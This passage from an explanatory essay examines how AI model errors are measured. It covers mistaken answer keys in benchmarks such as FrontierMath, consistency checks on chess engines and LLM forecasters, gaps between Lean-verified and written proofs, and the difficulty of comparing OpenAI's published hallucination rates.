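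Huang and colleagues also replaced the experts with AI agents that judged each other's verdicts. In every pairing, the resulting verdicts were more accurate than those of the agent under review, and it made little difference whether the stronger agent judged the weaker one or the reverse. They conclude that an auditor is limited more by the available evidence than by its skill in weighing that evidence. An auditor choosing between two arguments will still miss an error if neither side has found the paper that would expose it.

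### Mistakes in the answer key

If experts miss this many errors, some of the answer keys in other experiments must be wrong too. This matters more as models improve. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the key is wrong on 100 of them. A model that is right 60% of the time gives 400 wrong answers, and the key also marks about 60 of its right answers wrong. Faults in the key then account for 13% of its apparent errors. A model that is right 95% of the time gives 50 wrong answers and has about 95 right ones marked wrong, so faults in the key account for two thirds of its apparent errors. (This assumes that a wrong answer never happens to match a wrong key.)

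Huang and colleagues looked for such faults during the reviews that raised their estimates of DeepFact-Eval's accuracy on existing datasets. On SciFact, where the estimate rose from 84.6% to 94.7%, DeepFact-Eval had disagreed with the answer key on 29 of 188 claims. In 12 of these, the passage supplied as evidence for the key's verdict didn't support it. For example, the key marks as true the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer. The accompanying study found no convincing link with common variants of the gene, but it didn't rule out a link with a rare variant, which other research has found to raise the risk.

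For the other 17 disagreements, experts compared the two sides' evidence without knowing which side it came from. They couldn't decide seven cases, and they favoured the verifier in four of the remaining ten. The researchers assumed that the verifier was right in 40% of all 17, or about seven, and also counted all 12 mismatches in its favour. Both steps are generous to the verifier, because ten cases are too few for a reliable percentage and a verdict can be correct even if the passage quoted for it is poor evidence. Counting only the four cases that the experts decided in the verifier's favour would raise its accuracy to just 86.7%.

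The estimate for Factcheck-Bench, a set of claims from chatbot answers, is also uncertain. DeepFact-Eval disagreed with the answer key on 36 of 200 claims, and the revised accuracy of 93.0% implies DeepFact-Eval was right in 22 of those 36 cases. The researchers attribute 32 of the 36 to problems with the key elsewhere in the same paper, which would make the accuracy 98%. Some of the key's errors are plain, such as a "false" verdict on the claim that computing with an abacus doesn't need large amounts of energy. Other claims have no clear answer, such as one that China's Olympic success has been "remarkable".

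The largest disagreement was on ExpertQA, a dataset in which experts wrote questions and labelled sentences from models' answers. DeepFact-Eval disagreed with 90 of the 200 labels that the researchers sampled. Fourteen of those 90 were for sentences that made no checkable claim. Other experts rechecked 30 of the remaining 76 without seeing the original label or DeepFact-Eval's verdict, and they agreed with DeepFact-Eval on 28. These experts could use search engines and language models, so they may have made some of the same mistakes as DeepFact-Eval. Even so, many of the original labels were probably wrong.

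### How Epoch AI found the errors in FrontierMath

A much larger correction concerned FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI uses to test models. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours to solve. When Epoch AI introduced the test, second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about one problem in 20. Later, *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known, uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems, but Epoch AI assumed a rate of 10% to be cautious.

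Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the evaluation of GPT-5.2 Pro exposed faults in two of the hardest problems. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the grading program for one problem was faulty, and five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 had solved the problem without getting credit. The other problem itself contained a mistake. Epoch corrected it and ran the stronger models again, and two of them solved it. Epoch also corrected the wording of a problem it had published as an example, because several models had correctly answered the question as written, which wasn't the question its author had meant to ask.

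A systematic, AI-assisted review found most of the errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that this review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed that most of the flags were valid but wanted people to check them before it published new scores. The new version, released on 12 June, corrected 135 problems and removed 12, or 42% of the original 350 in total, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

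If the early estimate of one in 20 had been right, there would have been about 18 faulty problems instead of 147. The two figures may define an error slightly differently, but that is unlikely to explain an eightfold difference. The second reviewers probably missed many errors that the authors had also missed, because checking a research-level problem properly takes almost as much work as solving it. The 42% doesn't include any errors that both the AI-assisted review and the people who checked its results missed.

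The faults in the key had made the models look worse than they were. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical" and reports that all the models' scores rose on the corrected problems, while their rankings stayed similar.

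## Studies that wait for the outcome: forecasts and machine-checked mathematics

Researchers can check a forecast against the outcome, so nobody has to write an answer key. They can measure the consistency of a model's forecasts immediately and their accuracy once the outcomes are known. Early experiments measured only consistency, and some of them used chess instead of forecasts.

### Rotated chessboards and contradictory forecasts

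In 2023, Fluri and colleagues applied their P-and-Q rules to chess engines, which play far better than any human. The result of a game shows how well an engine plays overall, but not which of its evaluations during the game were wrong. The researchers therefore changed positions in ways that couldn't affect who should win, and checked whether the engine's evaluations changed.

Their main test was on Leela Chess Zero, which rates a position from −1 (a loss for the player to move) to 1 (a win). Rotating or reflecting the board shouldn't change the rating if neither side can castle and there are no pawns, which move in only one direction. Swapping the two sides' pieces shouldn't change it either. The rating should also stay the same after a player makes their only legal move, and almost the same after the move Leela recommends.

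| Change | Positions tested | Rating differs by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting the board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing the recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing a forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large failures were rare. Turning the board changed the rating by more than a quarter of the scale in 180 of the 200,000 positions (0.09%). In one position from a master-level game, Leela's estimate of Black's winning chances fell from 68% to 0% after Black played the move Leela had recommended, a blunder that gave White a chance to checkmate.

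The rates depend partly on the method. For rotations and reflections, the researchers used artificial positions and recorded the largest difference among several versions of each board, which gave Leela more chances to fail. When they also used a search program that kept altering positions to make the inconsistency worse, the share of positions with differences above 0.75 rose from 0.01% to between 0.08% and 0.2% in three runs. Letting Leela search eight times as far before rating a position cut the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

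Fluri and colleagues also tested whether forecasts by GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 followed four rules. The probabilities of an event and its opposite had to add up to 100%, different wordings of a question had to get the same probability, and the forecasts had to obey Bayes' rule. Forecasts of a quantity that can move in only one direction, such as how many people will have climbed Mount Everest by 2025, 2028 and later years, had to move only in that direction. The table shows how often each model broke a rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

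| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Different wordings | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that move in one direction | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

For an event and its opposite, a violation of this size means the two probabilities add up to less than 80% or more than 120%. GPT-4 gave such answers to about 19 of 175 pairs. To see how much of the inconsistency was random, the researchers also asked identical questions four times. Randomness accounted for less than a fifth of the large violations.

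The rows are hard to compare because each rule had its own scoring formula. For Bayes' rule, the score was the square root of the difference between the two products that should be equal. If the products are 0.25 and 0.20, the difference is 0.05, but the score is 0.22 and counts as a large violation. The high rates for Bayes' rule therefore come partly from the formula. The experiment also couldn't show whether the more consistent model forecast better, because the events had not happened yet.

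### Measuring inconsistency as a guaranteed profit

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) worked on both problems in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They measured every kind of inconsistency in the same unit, the profit someone could make by betting against the forecasts regardless of the outcome.

Suppose a model gives a party a 50% chance of winning an election and a 60% chance of not winning it. A bettor may move either forecast from p to a new value q. The bettor receives ln q − ln p dollars if the forecast event happens and ln(1 − q) − ln(1 − p) dollars if it doesn't. The bettor therefore gains money by moving a forecast towards what happens and loses money by moving it away.

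The bettor does best by lowering the first forecast to 44.9% and the second to 55.1%, so that they add up to 100%. This earns about 1 cent whether or not the party wins. If it wins, the bettor loses 10.6 cents on the first forecast and gains 11.7 cents on the second. If it doesn't, the bettor gains 9.6 cents on the first and loses 8.6 cents on the second.

For an event with forecast a and its opposite with forecast b, the guaranteed profit is

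V = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

With a = 0.5 and b = 0.6, this gives

V = −2 ln(√0.20 + √0.30) ≈ −2 ln(0.9949) ≈ 0.01

The profit is zero when the two forecasts add up to 100%. Paleka and colleagues counted 0.01 or more as a failed check.

The measure penalises inconsistency more heavily when a forecast is close to 0% or 100%. For example, forecasts of 89% and 1% add up to 90%, so they are also 10 points off, but the guaranteed profit is about 0.057, more than five times as high. Judged by the sum alone, the two cases would be equally bad, although the difference between 1% and 11% usually matters much more than the difference between 50% and 60%.

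### Whether inconsistent forecasters are less accurate

To measure accuracy, Paleka and colleagues used the Brier score. It is the average squared difference between the forecasts and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, fᵢ is a forecast and oᵢ is its outcome. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. Accurate probabilities also score better on average than exaggerated ones. If events of some kind happen 70% of the time, a forecaster who says 70% will average 0.21, while one who says 90% will average 0.25, the same as always answering 50%.

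The researchers used 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 questions that a program generated from news articles. All resolved in mid-2024, after every tested model's training data ended. Eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, forecast the answers with and without instructions to reason first.

The table lists the ten rules checked, where F(P) is the forecast that P will happen. The last two columns give the correlation between a forecaster's inconsistency, measured by guaranteed profit, and its Brier score. A correlation close to 1 means that more inconsistent forecasters were also less accurate.

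| Check | Rule | Forecasting sites | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | F(P) + F(not P) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | F(P) = F(Q) if P and Q mean the same | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | F(P) ≤ F(Q) if P implies Q | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And-or | F(P) + F(Q) = F(P or Q) + F(P and Q) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | F(P and Q) is no higher than F(P) or F(Q), and no lower than F(P) + F(Q) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
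| Or | F(P or Q) is no lower than F(P) or F(Q), and no higher than F(P) + F(Q) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | F(P or Q) = F(P) + F(Q and not P) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | F(P) × F(Q if P) = F(P and Q) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | F(P) × F(Q if P) × F(R if P and Q) = F(P and Q and R) | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | F(P) = F(P if Q) × F(Q) + F(P if not Q) × (1 − F(Q)) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
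| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check was among the best predictors of accuracy on both sets of questions. If a model gives a party a 60% chance of winning and a 50% chance of raising taxes if it wins, it should give a 30% chance that both will happen. Forecasters that broke this rule more badly were usually less accurate. The negation check was much less useful. On the news questions, forecasters that did better on it tended to have slightly worse Brier scores.

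Some checks may be poor predictors because a forecaster can pass them without knowing anything. Paleka and colleagues note that answering 50% to every question satisfies the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence rules. It also satisfies four others, and fails only the "but" check and the two conditional ones. Those three have the highest correlations on the news questions. The explanation fits less well for the questions from forecasting sites, where the "but" check has a correlation of only 0.20.

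Part of the relationship probably reflects general ability, because better models are more consistent and more accurate. Paleka and colleagues also correlated the Brier scores with error rates on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and found correlations of 0.55 for the site questions and 0.38 for the news questions, well below those for the conditional check. They excluded forecasters with a Brier score worse than 0.25, although including them would have made the consistency checks look better. But they tested few forecasters, all from 2024 or earlier, and acknowledge that later ones may not follow the same pattern.

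The results also depend on how forecast quality is measured. The researchers also calculated how far each set of forecasts was from the probabilities a forecaster would get by simulating the future many times and counting how often each event happened. With this measure, the correlation on the site questions rose from 0.20 to 0.77 for the expected-evidence check and from 0.62 to 0.85 for all ten checks combined.

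These correlations compare forecasters rather than individual forecasts. They could help a user choose between two models long before any event happens, but they don't show what share of bad forecasts a consistency check would catch. Flagging every failed check would be impractical because the reasoning model o1-mini failed the negation check on more than half of the pairs in both sets.

Making a model's forecasts more consistent also doesn't reliably make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a program that asks GPT-4o-mini a question and some related ones, then replaces the first answer with the value the bettor would have chosen. This made the forecasts more consistent with the rule the program used, but it didn't reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency with other rules.

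In the election example, the bettor makes 1 cent on the two forecasts together, but lowering the first from 50% to 44.9% makes that forecast worse if the party wins. Fluri and colleagues had a similar problem when they told GPT-4 to answer each question together with its opposite. Large violations of the negation rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9% of pairs, but large violations of the paraphrase rule rose from 12.5% to 17.3% of questions.

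Paleka and colleagues have also published 3,000 consistency checks built from 900 questions about events up to 2028. Researchers can use them to compare models' consistency now and see in 2028 whether the more consistent models were more accurate.

### What an outcome cannot settle

A single outcome can prove a prediction wrong only if the prediction was definite, meaning it gave the event a 0% or 100% chance. For example, the earlier company profile's claim that a second plant will open in spring 2028 is false if the plant doesn't open then. But if a model gives the opening a 70% chance and the plant doesn't open, the forecast may still have been reasonable, because events with a 70% chance fail to happen 30% of the time.

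Many forecasts together provide better evidence. If a model gives 70% to ten unrelated events and only five happen, that could easily be bad luck, since well-judged forecasts would do that badly about 15% of the time. If it gives 70% to 100 unrelated events and only 50 happen, the chance of such a poor result from well-judged forecasts is below one in 10,000. The forecasts were clearly too high as a group, but the outcomes don't show which of them were wrong.

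Some forecasts can never be checked against an outcome. If a forecast says that a party will raise taxes after winning an election, and the party loses, nobody will learn whether it would have done so. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a program that predicts whether a suspect will commit another crime. If a judge jails the suspect because of the prediction, nobody can see what the suspect would have done if free. A forecast can also change the outcome, as when a widely believed warning that a bank will fail leads customers to withdraw their money.

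Recorded outcomes can also be wrong. Paleka and colleagues used a language model with web access to determine the outcomes of the news questions, and estimate that it was wrong less than 5% of the time. Such errors hurt the best forecasters' scores most. If 5% of the recorded outcomes were wrong, someone who predicted every event correctly and with certainty would score 0.05 instead of 0, while someone who always answered 50% would still score 0.25.

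Questions based on articles can also be biased. Most have the answer "yes" because articles usually report things that happened, so a model could score well by expecting events too readily. Paleka and colleagues reduced this bias by having a language model change the people, places or organisations in some questions.

Waiting for outcomes takes time, so researchers often use questions about past events, but a model may have learned the answers in training. Suppose its training data contained the answers to 100 of 1,000 questions, and it gets a perfect score on those and a Brier score of 0.20 on the rest. Its overall score will be 0.18, which makes it look like a better forecaster than it is. Researchers can prevent this by removing questions that were settled before the model's training data ends, but only if the developer has reported that date correctly. Models with different training dates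 are also hard to compare fairly, because the one with more recent data has more information about the events leading up to each question.

Web search can also leak answers. A program that looks up a 2024 election in 2026 could be limited to pages published before the vote, but someone may have updated one of those pages afterwards. Paleka and colleagues wanted to test a forecasting system that reads the news but couldn't rebuild it because a news service it depended on was no longer available. Their results therefore provide little evidence about forecasters that search for current information.

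### What a computer checks in a proof

Mathematical proofs avoid most of these problems because someone can check a proof as soon as it exists, but checking one by hand is slow. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents a model's attempts at ten research-level problems and notes that it is hard to establish without expert review whether the attempts are correct.

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The author writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof in Lean. Lean then checks that each step follows from the definitions, results already proved in Lean and basic rules of logic. An author can fill a gap with the keyword "sorry" or add an unproved assumption as an extra axiom, so a file contains a complete proof only if it uses neither.

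If Lean accepts such a file, the theorem in it is true, unless Lean itself has a fault. If Lean rejects the file, the theorem may still be true, because the proof may only be missing a step or contain a mistake that is easy to repair. In a consistency check, by contrast, only a failure is conclusive.

The weak point of machine-checked proof is the translation of the claim into Lean. Suppose a model claims that a firm's revenue minus its costs is never negative, and someone translates this using Lean's natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). Subtraction of these numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Lean will therefore accept a proof of the translated claim, but the original claim is false, since a firm with revenue of €3 million and costs of €5 million has lost €2 million.

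A person therefore has to compare the Lean statement of the theorem with the original claim. This usually takes much less work than checking the proof, because a short theorem may need hundreds of pages of proof. But the person also has to check the definitions that the theorem uses, because a mistake in one of them can change what the theorem means.

### A verified theorem with a different written proof

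Even if the theorem is translated correctly, the proof that Lean checks may not be the one in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example. The theorem is that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. This is true, because p(x) equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). The researchers wrote a faulty proof that used (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead. At x = 0, this expression is −1, although p(0) is 1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to translate the faulty proof into Lean, it corrected the mistake and produced a proof that Lean accepted. Someone who knew only that Lean had accepted the translation might think that the written proof was correct.

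This can happen because an AI system typically keeps revising its translation until Lean accepts it. If the written proof contains a mistake, the system has to repair or replace that step to succeed. But the process doesn't require anyone to correct the written proof, so the error can remain in the paper.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in a much more important proof, which OpenAI released on 8 September 2026. The proof is meant to show that some solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, break down after a finite time. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the model took about 88 hours to develop the solution, and translating it into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

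One mismatch is in Lemma 8.6, an intermediate result. The paper claims that the first m + 4 derivatives of one function can be used to limit the size of another function and its first m derivatives. The Lean code doesn't prove this. Its closest results are weaker because they need m + 5 derivatives. The second mismatch is in a limit on a quantity involving the fluid's pressure. The paper and the code give different formulas for the limit and derive them in different ways.

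Bastounis and colleagues don't claim the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs. The final theorem can therefore be correct even if parts of the paper are not. But other mathematicians may also want to use the intermediate results, and anyone who relied on the paper's version of Lemma 8.6 would be relying on something the cited Lean code doesn't establish.

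Comparing the two versions by hand was difficult and slow, so Bastounis and colleagues also asked GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies. It described each of the two mismatches after about three minutes. The researchers had told it which result to examine, so this doesn't show how many mismatches it would find without that guidance.

They also argue that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing. In their analysis, the task is harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given computer program will eventually stop), which no program can solve in general. This argument is about whether a program could succeed in every case, not how often translations of ordinary papers go wrong.

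### Errors in OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The Navier–Stokes proof came with a complete Lean version, as did an earlier set of results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, where a model translated each argument into Lean. When OpenAI announced the earlier results, it stated that there had been no progress on the main problems for at least ten years. But according to Scientific American, experts found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. Lean can't detect this kind of error because the claim is about the history of the problems, not the mathematics.

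On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a much larger collection of 722 manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts form 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems. Most results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing time.

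About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and acknowledged that results without a Lean proof might contain errors.

The first errors were found within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three on 7 October because of a sign error. The mistake invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Some revisions repaired proofs or corrected statements, others clarified assumptions, and one only updated a citation.

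Published accounts differ on who found the problems, which matters for judging how well OpenAI's own checks work. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI says it found them in an internal audit. Infobae, citing Scientific American, reports that experts noticed the error that led to the withdrawals.

The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the collection, but this isn't an error rate, because three of them share a single mistake and some of the revisions didn't correct errors. More importantly, nobody has reported checking all the others. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch he suspects there are more errors to find. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but thinks some proofs will contain mistakes, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the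 results without a Lean proof.

Results without a Lean proof may also have a higher error rate than the ones Lean has checked. The proof could be missing because nobody tried to write one, because the model tried and failed because the argument was wrong, or because the result depends on mathematics that is hard to express in Lean. Without knowing how common each reason is, readers can't use the verified results to estimate how many of the others are correct.

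A random sample would give a better estimate. If 42% of the manuscripts have a Lean proof of their main result, about 420 don't. If experts checked 50 of these at random and found five with false main results, the estimated error rate would be 10%. But the true rate could easily be anywhere from 3% to 22%, or about 14 to 92 manuscripts. Checking even 50 would take a lot of work, because the subjects vary widely and many of the papers are hard to read.

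A mathematician writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. When the mathematician asked ChatGPT about some of the results, it called at least one of the best-known ones "a serious hallucination". That is a reason to examine the result, but it doesn't show that the result is wrong, because ChatGPT may have misinterpreted the paper.

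Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that its model failed to solve. If the failures included complete but incorrect proofs, outsiders could estimate how often the model produces a false proof and compare the kinds of mistakes in rejected and published work.

Bañuelos (2026) reports in *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)* that 719 of the 722 manuscripts were still available by 29 October, and that fewer than half had a Lean proof of their main result. Three days earlier, OpenAI had announced results on three more problems. It released the model's output for two of them, so other mathematicians could start checking it. The third result was a 1,147-page proof about the Yang–Mills equations, which underlie much of particle physics. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI has kept this proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it,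 so nobody else can check it for errors yet.

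## Samples of real conversations and reports from users

Nobody checks most of the answers that chatbots give each day, and there is no answer key for them. The companies that run the chatbots can estimate how many errors these answers contain by checking a sample. They can also study conversations in which a user reported a mistake, but those are a biased sample.

### How OpenAI estimates errors in everyday use

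OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the testing and safety report published with the model, describes a test that used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI had several models answer the prompts with web browsing turned on. A language model with web access then extracted the claims from each answer and checked them for minor and major errors.

The test compared the reasoning version of GPT-5, gpt-5-thinking, with its predecessor o3, and the faster version, gpt-5-main, with GPT-4o. OpenAI published these results:

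| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

If the first column is a share of all claims pooled together, gpt-5-thinking made about 34 incorrect claims in every 100 responses, and o3 made about 112. About 5 in every 100 of gpt-5-thinking's responses contained a major error, so most of its errors were minor or came from a few responses.

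These rates apply only to ordinary prompts with browsing. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with short answers, gpt-5-thinking got 40% wrong without web access, compared with 46% for o3.

### How far people agreed with the grader

To test the grader, OpenAI had people independently judge claims that the grader had extracted, and they agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI then examined the disagreements by hand and concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. That is plausible, since the DeepFact experts also missed many errors on their own. But, as with SAFE, reviewing only the disagreements misses cases where the grader and the people made the same mistake, and the people didn't look for claims that the grader had failed to extract.

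The 75% agreement is also hard to reconcile with the low error rates. Suppose people rechecked 1,000 of gpt-5-thinking's claims, of which the grader had marked 45 as incorrect. At 75% agreement, they would have disagreed with the grader on 250 claims. At most 45 of these could be claims that only the grader rejected, so people must have rejected at least 205 claims that the grader accepted. They would then have reported far more errors than the grader, which doesn't fit OpenAI's description. The rechecked claims probably included many more suspected errors than usual. If so, the 75% is little help in estimating how many errors remain among the claims the grader normally accepts.

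If the grader rejected only 45 of 1,000 claims, it can't have wrongly rejected more than 45, but the published rate puts no similar limit on the number of errors it missed.

Missed errors can also distort a comparison between models. Suppose o3 made 200 errors in 1,000 claims and the grader caught 127, while gpt-5-thinking made 100 and the grader caught 45 because its errors were harder to find. The published rates would be the same as in the table, and errors would seem to have fallen by 65% when they had actually fallen by 50%.

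OpenAI ran a second test on two public sets of prompts, LongFact and FActScore, with o3 as the grader. It found that gpt-5-thinking made over five times fewer factual errors than o3, with or without browsing. Because o3 graded its own answers as well as its successor's, any leniency towards its own mistakes would have made the gap look smaller, so it can't explain GPT-5's lead. But o3 checked claims in batches of ten, and DeepFact-Eval missed more errors when it did the same, so the absolute error rates in this test may be too low.

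### Why later figures are hard to compare

OpenAI again used representative prompts and a grader with web access to evaluate GPT-5.2, which it released in December 2025. The last three rows of this table show the results, as reported by the website AIGazine. The first row repeats OpenAI's August result.

| Model and test | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking, August 2025 | 4.5% | 4.8% |
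| GPT-5 Thinking, December 2025 | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking, December 2025 | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, December 2025 | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Between the two tests, GPT-5 Thinking's share of incorrect claims fell by three quarters, while its share of responses with a major error rose by half. OpenAI sometimes updates a model after release, but an update is unlikely to have caused both changes. The prompts, the grader or the method of counting probably changed. According to Gend's *GPT-5.2 System Card Explained*, the later results covered subjects such as tax, law and current events, which may differ from the mix of prompts used in August. The two tests therefore don't show that errors fell from 4.5% to 0.8% in four months. In the December test, GPT-5.2 had about a quarter fewer incorrect claims than GPT-5.

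OpenAI's main hallucination tests for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra in 2026 used conversations that users had flagged, so they don't provide a newer rate for ordinary use. OpenAI still samples ordinary conversations to look for misconduct. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, it randomly sampled text-only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Sol then rewrote the last answer in each conversation, and another program labelled the result.

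One of the labels, "fabricated facts", belongs to a set of tests for deceptive or otherwise misaligned behaviour, so it may not cover honest mistakes. The label is also unreliable. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the rate of fabricated facts seemed higher than for GPT-5.4, but OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from the conversations had caused false alarms. For example, if the software deleted a name the user had supplied, the model might seem to have invented it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol as very low but acknowledges that the program applying the label has lower precision.

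OpenAI also tested how realistic the method is by having GPT-5.5 rewrite answers in its own past conversations. The estimated rates for this group of behaviours typically differed from the real ones by a factor of 1.5, so a behaviour that occurred 10 times in 100,000 responses might appear to occur 15 times, or about 7.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of that model, lists an "internal hallucination benchmark" on which Astra scored 4.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 12.2%. OpenAI also claims that Astra was three times less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to misdescribe its own capabilities. Since 12.2 divided by 4.2 is about 2.9, the benchmark probably measures those misdescriptions rather than false claims about the world, so Astra's 4.2% is probably not comparable to GPT-5's 4.5%.

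The figure also changed after publication. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that early versions of the announcement gave 4.2%, a later one gave 2%, and OpenAI then restored the original number. OpenAI told her that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model and the test run. A change of a few points could double a rate of 4.2% or reduce it to almost zero.

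Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford University, told Forlini that OpenAI had given barely any details of this benchmark, not even the number of test items. The precision of the result depends on that number. If there were 500 items, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 2.8% to 6.3%. With 5,000, the range would narrow to between 3.7% and 4.8%.

Neither Anthropic nor Google appears to have published an error rate for a representative sample of ordinary conversations. Anthropic does test for factual errors, separately from hallucinations about the user's input, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. But results from different prompts and graders can't show which company's chatbot makes fewer mistakes in everyday use.

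### Tests on conversations that users flagged

OpenAI takes conversations in which users of earlier models reported a factual error, removes personal details, and tests whether a newer model does better on them. It chooses these conversations because they are especially likely to produce errors. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI warns readers to expect much higher error rates than in ordinary use, so only the comparison between models is informative.

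A new model's measured improvement in accuracy depends on whether one counts claims or responses. According to OpenAI, quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.4 doubles down on safety as competition heats up*, GPT-5.4's claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, but its responses were only 18% less likely to contain an error. OpenAI later found that GPT-5.5's claims were "23% more likely to be factually correct" than GPT-5.4's, but that its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because GPT-5.5 made more claims per response.

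An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose GPT-5.4 makes 10 claims per response, and each independently has a 10% chance of being wrong. About 65% of its responses then contain at least one error. If GPT-5.5's claims are 23% less likely to be wrong, each has a 7.7% chance of error. With 10 claims per response, 55% of its responses would contain an error. With 12.5 claims, about 63% would, a share 3% lower than GPT-5.4's. The average number of false claims per response would fall only from 1.00 to 0.96, but readers would get about 2.5 more true ones.

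This example assumes that OpenAI meant 23% fewer errors. Taken literally, "23% more likely to be factually correct" would mean that at most 81% of GPT-5.4's claims in these conversations were correct, because GPT-5.5's share can't exceed 100%.

In May 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), the new model made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on especially difficult flagged conversations, and 52.5% fewer on prompts about high-stakes subjects such as medicine, law and finance.

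OpenAI gives no starting rate for either reduction. If GPT-5.3 Instant made 200 inaccurate claims in 100 flagged conversations, a 37.3% reduction would still leave about 125. It is also unclear whether the percentages refer to the number of inaccurate claims or to their share of all claims. OpenAI advertises the new model's answers as more concise, and shorter answers can contain fewer errors without being more reliable. If a typical answer shrank from 10 claims to 8 and the share of inaccurate claims stayed the same, the number of inaccurate claims would fall by 20%.

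For GPT-5.6, OpenAI measured whether the new response contained any factual error and whether it repeated the error that the user had flagged. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the flagged ones significantly less often. So a model can avoid many of the mistakes that users noticed and still make nearly as many overall. Astra improved on both measures. OpenAI says it made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, with the largest gains when the models had little time to reason.

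### Errors that users don't report

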